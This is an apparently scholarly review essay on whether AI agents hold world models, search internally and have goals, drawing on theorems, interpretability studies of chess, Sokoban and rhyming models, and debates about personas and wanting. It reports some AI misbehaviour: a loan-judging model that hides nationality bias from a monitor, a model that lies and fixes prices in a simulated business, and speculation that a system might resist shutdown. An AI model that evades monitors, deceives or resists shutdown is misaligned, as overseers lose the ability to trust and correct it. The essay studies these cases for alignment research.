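Low regret therefore limits how often an agent can be wrong about clear bets. It says little about close bets, because a wrong choice there costs almost nothing. To deal with this, Nayebi sets a minimum margin γ and treats the two kinds of bet separately. If each test involves n attempts and the agent's average regret is δ̄, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

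t/√n + δ̄/c, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The first term allows for mistakes on close bets and the second for mistakes on clear ones.

With a minimum margin of 0.25, t is about 1.73 and c is about 0.667. If the average regret is 0.05 and each test involves 100 attempts, the two main terms are

1.73/√100 ≈ 0.17

0.05/0.667 = 0.075

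With 10,000 attempts, the first term falls to about 0.017, because close bets are a much smaller share of the total. The second stays at 0.075 however many attempts there are. Changing the margin can't bring it below the average regret of 0.05, because c is always less than 1, so reducing it further requires a more competent agent.

The bound is weaker than it looks because it averages over every possible transition. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of moving to each state average 1/20. Someone who knew nothing and guessed 0 for all of them would have an average error of 0.05, which is better than 0.075. For a large environment, the theorem guarantees something useful only if the agent's regret is very low.

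Nayebi shows that a competent agent needs memory when part of the environment is hidden. Suppose the mouse sees signs each morning that the cheese is either 75% or 25% likely to be on the left, but the fork looks the same every afternoon. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two kinds of day, it will bet on the left equally often on both. Over equal numbers of each kind, half of its bets will be on the less likely side and its regret will average a third. Any mouse with a lower average must have remembered something about the morning.

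Simple bets on hidden events don't reveal exact probabilities, because a mouse's best bet is the same whether the chance of cheese in the left arm is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between the event and a lottery with known odds. Suppose the mouse compares the left arm with each of ten lotteries, with odds of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the true chance of cheese is 0.8, the best policy prefers the arm to the first eight lotteries, and that fraction, eight out of ten, equals the true chance.

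In the fully observed case, the recovered model covers what each action would lead to, which is what a planner needs. But Nayebi proves that it doesn't generally cover what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. For example, one experimenter might toss a coin to decide whether to put cheese in both arms of a maze or neither, while another tosses a coin to decide which one arm gets it. If the mouse finds cheese on the left, the right arm also had some in the first maze but not in the second. No record of what happens after each turn can distinguish the two mazes, because in both of them each arm contains cheese half the time.

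### Does the agent use the model?

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, but "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". For example, suppose the mouse's responses to the lever tests for ten visits are stored in a table with 11 rows. The rows for k = 0 to 7 contain "second lever" and the rows for k = 8 to 10 contain "first lever". An observer can work out that the chance of cheese is about 0.8 by counting the "second lever" rows. The mouse looks up one row at a time and never counts them, so it never uses that probability.

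If a giant lookup table meets the theorem's conditions, its policy also encodes an accurate world model that an observer can extract, even though nothing in the table makes a prediction. The theorem therefore doesn't answer Garrabrant's question about architecture.

Limited memory is still a reason to expect competent agents to use such a model. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals covered by the original theorem grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that stored a separate response to each goal would soon run out of room, while the probabilities take up little space. Wentworth's argument about limited memory supports the same conclusion. But this reasoning depends on the agent having to handle a wide range of goals with limited storage. Richens and colleagues need only a small set of goals for their proof, and an agent trained on just that set might be able to memorise its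 responses.

Researchers would have to intervene on a particular agent's internal state to find out whether it uses a model, and they can't do that with a method based only on the policy. Such a method can also fail to detect a model that the agent has, because an agent that predicts accurately but plans badly may not meet the theorem's conditions.

### Why a model is not enough for search or caring

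An agent can use a model without searching. The mouse could store the number 0.8 and press the second lever whenever k/10 is below it. This rule gives the right response in all 11 tests and depends on a prediction about the maze, but the mouse doesn't generate plans or score their results. Adlam and colleagues cite the 2025 theorem to support a definition of agency in which an agent uses its world model to compare the consequences of different actions. The theorem supports only the claim that the agent has the information needed for this comparison.

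The long goals in the proof also require less planning than their depth suggests. After pressing a lever, the mouse has to keep returning to the fork and turning left, but it has no deadline. Cifuentes shows that an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first choice, because it will eventually make all the necessary attempts, so only the first choice requires reasoning. A goal with thousands of subgoals can therefore test whether an agent can judge probabilities without testing whether it can plan thousands of steps. Cifuentes notes that rewarding speed would change which policy is best, and that the extension to hidden states might then fail.

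The theorems provide even less evidence about caring, because they take the agent's goal as given. Like planning, the method of Richens and colleagues starts with a goal, but it uses a policy to find a world model rather than the reverse. It can't determine what an agent wants from its behaviour, a problem Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be ambiguous. The agent also has to pursue whatever goal it receives, so a mouse that insisted on finding cheese would fail whenever its assigned goal was to visit an empty arm. The proofs don't support the further claim that an agent must want something to complete long tasks.

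Of Nayebi's results, the one about lasting internal states comes closest to describing caring. When the right bet depends on which of several conditions currently holds, and the latest observation doesn't reveal which, an agent with low regret must keep track of the condition in memory. Nayebi compares such states to emotions and to the bodily signals that influence many decisions at once, without claiming that the agent feels anything. Suppose one experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left and another usually puts it on the right. The mouse might have to remember which of them stocked the maze that morning. This memory would last all day and affect every bet about the arms, but a mouse with no interest in cheese would need it just as much to bet correctly.

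## Looking for search inside trained networks

Theorems about competent behaviour can show that a policy contains information about the world, but not whether the system uses that information to search. Researchers can investigate this by looking inside a trained neural network. A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. Researchers can read these numbers, called the network's internal activity, while the network runs, and can change them to see what effect this has.

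### Three tools and their limits

Suppose a network controls a robot mouse in the maze. Researchers can train a probe on the network's activity from many runs, paired with the arm the mouse then entered. If the probe can predict the turn on new runs while the mouse is still in the corridor, the activity contains information about the turn, but the network may not use it. A car's speedometer helps to predict when the car will arrive, but disconnecting it doesn't slow the car down. The probe might also have learned to solve the maze itself, so researchers compare it with probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network. A probe that fails proves little, because the network may hold the information in a form the probe can't read.

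Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on two similar inputs, such as a maze with cheese on the left and one with cheese on the right. They then rerun the first maze, replacing one piece of the network's activity with its counterpart from the second run. If the mouse now turns right, that piece of activity carried something the choice depended on. The result applies to the difference between those two mazes and may not hold for others.

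Researchers can also ablate a component, which means switching it off, usually by setting its output to zero. If the mouse starts choosing badly, it needed the component, but the component may support the network's general functioning rather than search. It is therefore useful to switch off comparable components too and check that this does less damage. If ablating the original component changes nothing, another part of the network may have done the same job.

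None of these tools detects search directly. A network could represent the move after its next one, and rely on that representation, without evaluating any alternative. Evidence of run-time search has to show that the network represents several candidates and chooses between them based on their predicted results.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, a program built on the same principles as AlphaZero. The researchers turned off its tree search and kept only the network that proposes moves, which plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess. Leela's developers had trained this network to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned to look ahead by itself to imitate those results, or had only learned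 which moves tend to look good.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates from h4. Leela's network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test whether its choice of the knight move depended on the activity at h4, where the rook would land later.

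For the patching test, they made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that the changes would matter mainly to a player who foresaw the later moves. Replacing the activity on the square of the follow-up move reduced the probability of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

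Switching off components showed how the information travels. Leela's network has attention heads, which copy information from one square to another, and one of them often carries information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues set a single number in that head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Other heads follow the ways that particular pieces move. When the follow-up move was by a rook, blocking information from leaving that move's square through the "rook heads" did a lot of damage, while blocking it through the heads for other pieces did little. The network therefore seems to use a small piece of a world model to work out what a rook on h4 would attack before the rook gets there.

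A probe could also predict the follow-up move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random parameters.

These results concern difficult positions that Leela solved, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each position and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead, and evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves. That is closer to search, although how far the network looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

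### Winning moves that the network drops

The network doesn't always play the move its look-ahead favours. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output was a different move. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

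To check whether the middle layers had only guessed correctly by luck, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern. The square of the follow-up move still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could read the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one forced checkmate, the network gave the correct move a probability of only 5.8%. Setting the same single number in the attention head to zero reduced this to 1.0%, so look-ahead still supported the move even though the network didn't play it.

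The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues measured this preference using the handwritten evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish, such as king safety. The early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, while the late layers gave increasing weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

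They then changed the activity in the second-to-last layer so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Changing the activity in random directions helped much less. This is strong evidence that a preference for safe play causes many of the errors, but it doesn't fully explain them. With the same change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the 10,000-puzzle set that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than restore answers the network had already found.

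The training objective did not cause these errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data on these positions, it devoted an average of 93% of its visits to the correct move. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution. The preference for safety probably comes from ordinary games, where it is useful. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the final layer raised the rating from 1670 to 2268.

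A network can therefore contain a search-like algorithm that finds the right answer and still choose its output on some other basis. The mouse that combined planned and stored values did much the same when it turned left for worthless cheese. An observer could wrongly conclude from Leela's final move alone that the network had not looked ahead, and a researcher who knew only about the look-ahead would predict the wrong move.

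Leela's network also has an output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate is better for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network plays, so a program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would nearly always get the puzzle right. This suggests that the preference for safety influences the choice of move directly, much as one of Turner and Pope's shards might bid for a plan, rather than through a judgement that the safe move leads to a better position. The internal look-ahead may use a different estimate, though, so the preference could still be part of an evaluator that gives risky positions a lower score, as a defender of the search view might say.

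### Plans in a Sokoban network

Leela learned from the results of searches, which might make look-ahead unusually likely. The puzzle game Sokoban allows a test without that kind of training. The player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Several groups have studied a type of network that processes the board three times before each move and carries its activity over to the next move. Its training was model-free, meaning that it received rewards for progress but no world model or planning algorithm.

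Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, decided in advance that the network would count as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

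To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They added the activity pattern for "never step here" to the squares on the short path, and the pattern for the right direction to the first square of the long one. The network then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. Similar changes made it push a box along a longer route in 56% to 81% of cases. Random patterns of similar strength worked in at most about a third of cases. The map of arrows also changed, so the network appeared to have adopted a new plan.

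Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Their results also show that probes can be misleading. A probe for the player's own movements was fairly accurate, scoring 72 out of 100, but changing the activity it read altered the player's action as intended in only 7% of cases, compared with 49% for the box-movement probe.

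The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other games. When they made the network wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Training seems to have taught the network to delay until its plan was better. People who think caring involves more than scoring plans can cite whatever decides when an agent should think as an example. In this network, a learned habit of pacing is part of what decides that.

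The 2024 study distinguished having a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from searching for one. It found strong evidence that the network has plans but could not find a place where the network stored a value for each plan. It therefore concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, described much of the mechanism. For each direction, the network has channels whose activity on a square means that a box or the player will move that way from there. It builds a plan in these channels as follows:

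- It marks a few moves next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
- Learned connections extend each path by a square at a time, and prefer to go straight on when they can.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it.
- Where two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the proportion of levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the remaining channels. In a level with two equally good routes, switching off the connections through which the two plans suppressed each other left both active. This is much closer to search, since the network holds competing plans and has a way to choose between them. The connections that extend the paths are also part of a world model, because they encode where each move leads.

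Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, the kind of learned searcher that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. The network represents where the targets are, and the activity along a path behaves somewhat like a score. However, the 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and the network's preference for short routes doesn't appear in any score. It arises only because a short path joins a box to a target sooner and then suppresses competing paths. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. In a textbook planner, they could have done this by changing the number assigned to each step. Here the preference is built into the search process, so a planner can behave as though it values something that its evaluator doesn't contain.

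### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model had to write a second line that rhymed, and it wrote one ending in "rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". According to Anthropic, the researchers had guessed that the model would write most of the line without much forethought and pick a rhyme at the end.

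TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented the finding as a challenge to the view that such models are only sophisticated autocomplete, but the two descriptions are compatible. A network predicts the next word of a poem better if it represents roughly how the line will continue, so training on prediction can favour planning.

Two studies from 2026 tested whether other models do the same. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning for a rhyme into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of the target rhyme, and in backward planning, that representation influences the words leading up to the rhyme. The study reports evidence of both in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

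In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from activity at the line break than from activity at the next word. Ma and Rui then replaced the line-break activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this made up to 63% of the second lines end in the new rhyme. In every other model, including larger ones, the replacement had almost no effect, even though the probe could still predict the rhyme. Those models continued to depend on the last word of the first line.

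Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, which carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. Their patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. The imprecision hardly matters, because the difference between the models is so large.

Their negative result doesn't necessarily contradict *What's the plan?*. Someone writing a couplet could choose "night" early and lead up to it, or could glance back at "fright" near the end of the line. Changing "fright" would affect both writers. A model that relies on the last word of the first line might therefore choose its intermediate words to suit a rhyme without storing the plan at the line break. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look at the intermediate words as well as the rhyme.

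Evidence for longer plans is weaker. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from a model's activity at the paragraph break. In a model with 3 billion parameters, they recovered about as much as someone could guess from the paragraph's first five tokens (words or pieces of words). From the activity at the start of an answer, they could recover its general subject but few details. In another model, Gemma 2 9B, activity related to the next paragraph's topic appeared mainly at the break, even when the prompt had specified the topics of both paragraphs. They call this model relatively myopic, but note that failing to decode a plan doesn't prove there isn't one. A model can also keep longer plans in its written output, which these methods don't examine.

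A model that chooses a rhyme in advance has a target and a way to approach it, but it can choose the rhyme without comparing candidates by score. So far, the Sokoban network provides better evidence of search than any of the language models.

### Are language models tables of shallow circuits?

In March 2026, a writer on an AI safety forum proposed an explanation for why language models had become so capable without relentlessly pursuing goals. On this account, a language model is something like a giant lookup table whose entries are small circuits rather than answers. Each circuit does a limited job in a few steps, and the network stores a huge number of them by having them share neurons. One circuit's output can be another's input, so the model can combine circuits to do complicated things without general-purpose search.

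The writer thought this matched how the models behave. When they fail at a problem, they often try another strategy instead of using the details of the failure to devise a better one, and when they cheat, they seem to do so opportunistically. It would also be good for safety, because if a model contains a large but finite number of circuits, training could in principle find and weaken the bad ones, leaving nothing to work against the developers. The writer called parts of this very speculative and had not worked out what happens when a model writes a long chain of reasoning, which lets it carry out many more steps.

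Some critics accepted the description but not the conclusions. They pointed out that people also rely on rough heuristics and a small short-term memory, yet can still plan. Simple parts can form a system that behaves very differently from any of them. Electronic logic gates, for example, can be combined to run any program, so checking each gate would reveal little about what the program will do. Another critic asked what it would mean for a circuit that does addition to have good or bad aims.

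The writer had also argued that each new token carries only about ten bits forward, which would make it hard to maintain a plan. A reader replied that the model can also use the internal activity it computed at earlier words. The couplets support this reply, since Gemma-3-27B uses activity stored at the line break to choose a rhyme several words later.

The limited number of steps is a less serious obstacle to looking ahead than it seems. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied transformers, the type of network behind language models, on the task of finding a path through a network of one-way links. They proved that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can check whether the target lies within

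1 + 2^(k−3)

steps of a possible next move. That is 5 steps with five layers and 129 with ten. The distance grows so quickly because each extra layer can join together two stretches that the previous layer has already found. Their proof that training can produce a searcher covers only a two-layer version, which learns from carefully chosen examples and writes out each step, including the steps back from dead ends. The result for deeper networks shows what they could compute, not what training will make them compute.

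There is also good evidence that networks use heuristics. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and others, who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of a general method. The experiments on chess and Sokoban show that training can also produce search-like computation, even in fairly small networks. A network can contain both heuristics and search-like computation, and the two can compete to determine its output.

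This competition also bears on another claim about lookup tables. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that a language model can do only tasks that closely resemble ones in its training data. It predicts that a task's rarity will hurt models' performance more than people's, for instance if both have to play chess with slightly altered rules. The theory is hard to test without a measure of similarity, and it is about performance, so it doesn't explain what causes failures. Leela's forgotten puzzles are rare positions that it gets wrong, as the theory would predict. But Sandmann and colleagues recovered winning moves from the network, which they couldn't have done if it had only stored familiar responses.

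## Whose goal it is when a language model acts

Suppose a language model controls a robot mouse in the maze. A program sends the model a description of the two arms, with their odds, and the instruction "get the cheese". The model writes some reasoning and ends with the word "left". The program turns the robot left, reports the result to the model and requests the next move. The robot usually reaches the cheese, so an onlooker might say that something here wants it. There are at least four candidates:

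- The trained network, whose parameters are the same for every user.
- The character that the network writes as, such as a helpful assistant.
- The written reasoning, which can contain a goal and a plan that then guide the network's next words.
- The surrounding program, which keeps the instruction, carries out the moves and calls the network again.

One way to compare the candidates is to replace a part and see whether the robot still goes for cheese. If the instruction changes to "get the water", the robot goes right, because the left arm never contains water. The network hasn't changed, so it can't have fixed the target by itself. If someone swaps in another company's network and keeps the instruction, the robot still goes left. The goal of getting cheese therefore seems to belong to the text and the program. But this test covers only the goal in the instruction. The network might also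 bring goals of its own, such as finishing quickly, that would survive a change of instruction.

### Predicting a character who has a goal

In pretraining, the first stage of training, gradient descent adjusts a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, including novels, interviews and forum arguments. To predict the text of a jealous character's letter, the model has to represent the character's jealousy in some form, but it doesn't have to be jealous itself.

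*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot's network, together with the procedure that picks words from its predictions, to a simulator. The simulator has no beliefs or goals, though the characters it produces can appear to have them. On this view, a user who tricks a chatbot into making threats has brought out a different character rather than exposed the network's hidden agenda.

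Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how a chatbot can differ from a person. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. If the user regenerates that final answer, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person who had really chosen an object could not do this. Shanahan and colleagues add that the chatbot could easily commit to an object by recording it in notes hidden from the user. Written reasoning can therefore supply a commitment that the network didn't make by itself, and it could supply a goal in the same way.

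They were mainly describing networks that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. They also concede that the difference between role-playing an agent and being one starts to look unimportant when a chatbot can send emails. A robot that role-plays wanting cheese still takes the cheese. The difference matters more for predicting what happens when the conversation changes, because a new prompt can replace the character.

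Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic extend the idea to finished products in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They propose that post-training, the later stages that turn a predictor into a product, mostly refines one character, which they call the Assistant. In one example, they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it very implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so the network had probably produced a typical secret for an AI character.

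Better evidence comes from experiments that train a model to insert security flaws into code without being asked. In unrelated conversations, the model then expresses a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, even though the model learns to write essentially the same code. Marks and colleagues explain that inserting flaws unasked suggests a malicious character, while doing so on request suggests an obedient one. This effect of the request would be hard to explain if training only strengthened particular responses.

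### Is there anyone behind the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for all of an AI system's goal-directed behaviour. At one end of the range of possibilities they describe, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. At the other, it is like a shoggoth, an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

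They also describe an intermediate case, in which a developer trains a model to keep users engaged and the network learns to switch to another character whenever a user seems bored. The system then steers towards engagement even if none of its characters wants that, so someone who understood every character perfectly would still miss the goal. The mechanism could be very simple, and it might stop working in situations unlike those in training.

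Other writers look outside the network for what has the goal. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) also argues that characters are real, and that one character can persist even when several models take turns producing it. This fits the robot mouse, which can continue with the same plan after someone replaces its network.

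*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which combine a model with a program that stores plans and other information in ordinary language. It argues that many philosophical theories imply that such systems can have beliefs and desires. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) is more cautious, but suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could make it more legitimate to speak of an agent's desires. If the robot's program saves the note "still need cheese" overnight, the robot can resume its search the next morning without a new instruction. The note is a lasting target, though a user can easily delete it.

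### Systems with no goal of their own

The forum post *FAQ* defines the predictor view by calling a system "goal agnostic" if it meets two conditions. First, the system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, so its preferences are best described only in terms of how its outputs depend on its inputs. Second, a random sample of its behaviour is extremely unlikely to come from a capable optimiser that resists correction.

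The post shows why both conditions are necessary by imagining a machine with a switch. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. The machine has no unconditional preferences, because its aims depend on the switch, but nobody would call it safe. A language model's prompt is like a switch with an enormous number of positions, and very few of them produce something so dangerous.

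According to one argument, learning to predict makes a network goal agnostic. Suppose a network learns to predict two players, one of chess and one of antichess, where the aim is to lose all one's pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affects the network's predictions for ordinary chess, those predictions become less accurate, and gradient descent corrects this. The network has to make each preference depend on the game. The more people with different aims the training text covers, the fewer preferences could improve predictions for all of them. A network that learned to predict only one person would not have this protection, because that person's preferences would always apply.

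The network could still have the goal of predicting well, and might sacrifice one prediction to make later ones easier. Suppose it normally has a 60% chance of getting each of two words right. Choosing an odd first word could lower its chance on that word to 50% but raise its chance on the second to 90%, increasing the expected number of correct words from 1.2 to 1.4. This doesn't work in ordinary pretraining, because the second word comes from existing text and the network's guess at the first can't change it. It would work if a trainer instead let the network write the text and rewarded the total number of correct predictions.

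Even if this argument is right, a goal-agnostic system can still play chess to win or produce a dangerous plan when a prompt calls for it. The claim is only that it won't do so by default. The definition also depends on which description of the system is best. An observer who counts the words on a screen as part of the outside world might describe the system differently.

### What reinforcement learning changes

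Reinforcement learning rewards text for what it achieves instead of for how well it matches existing text. Suppose a trainer rewards the robot's model whenever the robot reaches the cheese. The model becomes more likely to produce any words that lead the robot there, including words no person would have written.

*FAQ* compares two ways of training a simulated two-legged walker. One gives it 100 points only if it gets far enough. The other gives partial rewards at each step for progress and for moving like a person. The first walker might flop along like a fish, or use a bug in the simulation to shoot sideways. Its reward constrains behaviour much less, so training could produce a wider range of internal mechanisms, including some that pursue a goal in every situation. *FAQ* suggests that GPT-4 and Claude 2 had probably moved slightly away from goal agnosticism, but not enough to make them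 less useful. Developers have since trained models much more heavily on long tasks with rewards for success, so that judgement may not apply to current models.

We can't tell from the reward alone whose goal the resulting behaviour serves, because training could produce a character that wants to succeed, a mechanism that selects characters, or a set of habits. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model trained to judge loan applications. It was rewarded for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which raised its reward without alerting the monitor.

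The model may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about certain nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but they want more evidence. They suggest changing what the model believes about the monitor and seeing whether its summaries change, a test that resembles outcome devaluation.

### Plans from one part and goals from another

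People often get their goals and their plans from different sources. Someone who wants to change career may ask an adviser how to do it, and a good adviser sets their own wishes aside. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies both the plans and the actions while trying to follow the patient's wishes. Writers on AI safety have used such cases to argue that an AI agent need not be a single unit, an idea known as decomposed agency.

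One account divides an agent into four features: goals, the ability to plan, knowledge of its situation, and the ability to act. In the robot mouse, the instruction supplies the goal, the network does most of the planning, the sensors provide information about the situation, and the motors carry out the actions. The program that connects these parts is called "scaffolding" in AI.

This explains how the whole system can pursue cheese although no part of it both wants cheese and knows how to get some. It doesn't prove that a strong planner would have no goals. The people who proposed the division acknowledge that developers might find it hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it some. A network's own interests could distort its advice, just as an adviser's can. A network that had learned to prefer short tasks might describe the lever and the door as not worth the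 trouble, and the robot would go for the water even though nobody had changed its instruction.

Letting a model choose its goals can reveal some of these preferences. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), five models picked their own goals in a task borrowed from cognitive science. Most were more likely than people to choose easy goals and to repeat their previous choice. Most also favoured the first goal offered, which people did not. A preference for easy goals could count as a lasting concern, but favouring the first option looks more like the habit of the mouse that always turns left.

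### Do long tasks require wanting?

The AI systems of 2023 were bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and they didn't seem to want much. The AI researcher Nate Soares argued that year that these were more or less the same fact, and he expected both to change together.

Soares used wanting "in the behaviorist sense" to mean causing a particular outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside the system. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long tasks in the real world involve surprises that no advance plan can cover. A system that switched to a new target at every setback would rarely finish, so one that reliably finishes must keep returning to the same target.

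Soares added that this target need not be the one developers trained for or asked for. Training might produce a mix of aims that happened to correlate with success, as natural selection did in people. A system that was very good at removing obstacles might then treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle. Soares admitted that this part of the argument had even less support.

Critics objected that the argument used "want" in two senses. Suppose a model can identify which action would get a robot the most cheese, and can do so equally well for water. If a program keeps querying the model for the best next action to get cheese, and the robot carries it out, the robot will persist through a long search. It wants cheese in the behaviorist sense, but its owner can change what it wants by editing the instruction. The usual arguments about AI risk concern goals that people can't change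 so easily. Another critic pointed out that people can pursue almost any goal for a while without organizing their whole lives around it.

One reply was to attribute the goal to the whole system. The network might have no goal even if the program that repeatedly calls it has one. As tasks get harder, developers have a reason to let the whole system deal with more obstacles by itself, so it could become dangerous without the network ever acquiring a goal. This reply defends Soares's claim about persistence, but the claim that the target may differ from the instruction needs separate evidence.

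A critic also predicted that AI would manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without having general goals that carried over from one situation to another. The critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would be able to write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If it could, the critic gave an 85% chance that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Another participant replied that the disagreement was almost entirely about what "tool-like" meant, and that nobody yet knew how to measure it. So even a clear result on the novels would not have settled the argument.

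As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they deal with many obstacles in doing so. This supports Soares's view that persistence would increase with the ability to do long tasks. The best test of where the target comes from is *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), in which agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. In earlier experiments of this kind, every model drifted from its assigned goal to some extent. Most of the newer models kept to their goal under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

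The newer models could hold a goal, but the text in front of them could replace it. This fits the critics' picture of a goal as an adjustable target better than the idea of a fixed concern inside the network. The experiment tested only an assigned goal, so it doesn't rule out other aims that training put in the network. Marks and colleagues describe a simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise profits, agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. The instruction again supplied the goal, and the problem was how the model pursued it.

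### Separating effort from ability

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Many measures, including maximum entropy goal-directedness, mix the two together. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them by comparing a model's result with the best result its abilities would allow:

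GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

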